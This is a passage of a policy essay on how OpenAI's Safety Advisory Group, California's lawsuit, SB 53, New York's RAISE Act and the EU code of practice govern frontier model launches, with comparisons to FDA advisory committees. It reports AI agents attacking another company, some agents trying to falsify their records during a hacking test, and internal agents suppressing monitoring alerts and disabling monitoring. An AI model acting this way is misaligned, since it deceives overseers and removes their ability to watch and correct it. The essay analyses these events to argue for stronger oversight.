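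California bases the case on two broad laws, one against public nuisances and one against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state links the two by alleging that OpenAI's disregard for safety endangered the public. If a court accepts that misleading safety promises are an unfair business practice, the Preparedness Framework could become enforceable much as an advertisement is.

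The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Such an order would restrain the company far more than a recommendation from the SAG. But courts act slowly, and this one became involved only after agents had broken into another company. It can't replace someone with the power to delay a launch the week before.

### What the law adds

Three sets of rules affect how a company reviews its models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

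| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The company must describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house | Broadly similar, with a new state office to oversee developers | The company must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and independently checking risk, and provide enough resources |
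| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Published framework | The company must follow it and must not make materially misleading statements about it | Broadly similar | Signatories commit to carrying it out, and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

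None of these rules requires a company to have a body like the SAG, to put outsiders on it or to follow its advice. OpenAI could satisfy California's rule on internal review by accurately describing an advisory group whose advice the CEO can ignore.

The rule on following a published framework is more useful because it addresses part of the objection from Coggins and colleagues. A company that skips a promised safeguard can now face a fine. But California mostly punishes broken promises, so a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less or by wording its promises vaguely.

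OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework three months after the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex and named it as its framework under California law. The document does not include the disputed requirement about misalignment. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as covering cases where its practices go beyond what the law requires, so it could argue that breaking this stricter document does not violate SB 53. California could still argue that the company had misled people about its safety practices. There is no evidence that OpenAI left the requirement out to create a defense under SB 53, but the omission has that effect.

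#### Which incidents count

California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from stolen model weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody. Some of the agents tried to falsify their records, but they were taking a hacking test, so lawyers could argue about whether the attack met the definition. A later episode seems closer to meeting it. The Associated Press reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

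Under OpenAI's response plan, staff sort possible incidents, investigate them and decide whether the law requires a report. The company therefore makes the first judgement, and it has a reason to read the definition of a reportable incident narrowly.

#### Who can complain

SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with authority to deal with it. Large developers must offer an anonymous channel and brief their directors on the reports every quarter.

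That protection probably wouldn't have covered Korbak's messages to METR or Balesni's to Greenblatt, because neither recipient is on that list. To be protected, an employee has to go to her superiors or the government, but outside researchers may be the only people who know enough to tell her whether her worry is justified.

#### How the EU enforces its rules

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models and impose fines under the AI Act. In a serious case, it can restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it from the European market. This power is much closer to a veto than anything in the two American laws.

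The code also sets out what a framework must contain, which makes it harder for a signatory to protect itself with vague wording. OpenAI commits to assessing its framework every year and to preparing a repair plan if it finds it hasn't followed the code. This is a decent practice, but it depends on OpenAI noticing and admitting its own failures.

### How much can advice achieve without a veto?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has decades of experience with advisers who can't block a decision. Before it approves a new drug, it can ask a committee of outside specialists to vote on whether the benefits outweigh the risks, but it doesn't have to follow the vote.

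Daval and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs*, compared advisory committees' votes with the FDA's decisions from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's action matched the vote in 88% of cases. The agency granted approval after 97% of the votes in favour, but also after about a third of the votes against.

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found more disagreement in an earlier study covering 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from its committees' advice 22% of the time, and it was more cautious than the committees in about three quarters of those cases. The studies cover different years and count different decisions, so the frequency of the FDA's departures is clearer than their direction.

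High agreement doesn't prove that the committees have much influence. Suppose the FDA and a committee would independently reach the same verdict on 85 drugs out of 100 from the same trial data. Persuasion would then explain very little of an 88% agreement rate. The FDA also prepares the briefing papers and chooses the questions, so it may influence the committees' advice.

The case of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, shows more clearly that advice can have consequences even when it is rejected. In November 2020 an FDA advisory committee considered whether the drug's one positive trial could serve as the main evidence that it worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June. Three committee members resigned, Congress investigated, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, sharply restricted payment for it.

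The committee failed to stop the approval, but the public could see that the agency had gone against its advice. Doctors and insurers could read the experts' reasons and make their own decisions.

The SAG has almost none of the features that made this possible. FDA committees consist mostly of outside specialists, whom the agency screens for financial conflicts, and they usually meet and vote in public. If OpenAI's leadership rejected the SAG's advice on a model, customers would probably never find out.

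The decision-makers differ even more. The FDA is a regulator and doesn't sell the drug. It may well want to please patients or avoid delays, but it can also get into serious trouble for approving something dangerous, and it sometimes overrides its advisers to be stricter. OpenAI's leadership earns money from the product, so it has much less reason to overrule a recommendation to launch than one to wait.

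An organisation that doesn't want advice can often avoid asking for it. OpenAI's leadership can decide without the SAG. Likewise, the FDA usually decides which drugs to send to a committee, and it held only 18 drug committee meetings in 2021, compared with 50 in 2012.

### What would make the advice harder to ignore?

OpenAI could copy the most useful part of the FDA's system with little effort. After removing details that would help attackers, it could publish the SAG's recommendation on each major launch, any dissent, and leadership's reasons if it didn't follow the recommendation. Members might write more cautiously for the public, but leadership would find it harder to overrule them quietly.

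#### A veto

A veto would help when the SAG objects and leadership wants to go ahead. It wouldn't have helped with the reported Bing test, which took place without a review, or with a schedule like GPT-4o's unless the group was willing to say that a week was too short. A veto would also give the CEO a stronger reason to appoint agreeable people, since the CEO couldn't overrule the group.

A temporary block might work better. If the SAG objected to releasing a model rated High or Critical, the launch would wait until the board's Safety and Security Committee had ruled, perhaps within ten days. The CEO alone could no longer override the objection, and an overcautious SAG couldn't hold up a useful model for months. The directors would also hear about the dispute in time to act on it.

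#### Independent members

OpenAI could add outside experts to the SAG on fixed terms of perhaps three years, and let only the board remove them. These experts wouldn't need a promotion from the people they were advising. Even if they lost every vote, they could put their disagreement on the record.

Independent experts are hard to find. Many people who understand frontier models work for an AI company, used to, or hope to. Outsiders would also know less about OpenAI's systems than its own staff, and would depend on that staff for evidence. A virologist on the group could judge whether a model's laboratory advice was dangerous, but she might not realise that an important test was missing. A mixture of insiders and outsiders therefore seems better than a wholly external group.

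#### Internal audit

Jonas Schuett argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that these developers should adopt internal audit, which banks and other large companies already use. Internal auditors are employees, but they report to the board instead of to senior management. They check whether the company's ways of managing risk are adequate and whether staff follow them. Schuett suggests they could also give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and receive complaints from whistleblowers.

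Auditors would check the SAG's work and what leadership did with it, while the SAG would still decide whether a model was safe. For GPT-5.3-Codex, they could have looked for evidence of how staff understood the misalignment requirement before anyone complained. OpenAI's explanation would look much weaker if staff had assumed in earlier documents that a High cyber rating was enough, and much stronger if those documents all mentioned autonomy.

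Internal audit would be a fairly cheap improvement, and signatories to the EU code are already expected to do something similar. But the company still pays the auditors, and their reports achieve nothing if the directors don't act on them. Schuett accepts that internal audit might not be sufficient and presents it as an obvious first step.

#### Outside auditors

An outside auditor could check the same things with less fear of the CEO, something OpenAI's embedded assessors are not doing. But the company would normally choose and pay the auditor, so the auditor would face a milder form of the SAG's problem. An auditor hoping to be rehired may soften its findings, as investors in badly audited companies have often discovered. OpenAI could reduce this pressure by having the board committee hire the auditor on a multi-year contract that management couldn't cancel.

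A regulator could go further by choosing the auditor or receiving the full report directly. California's law does not require an outside audit of whether a company follows its framework. If it did, the state might have learned which policies OpenAI had broken, if any, without fighting over subpoenas after an attack.
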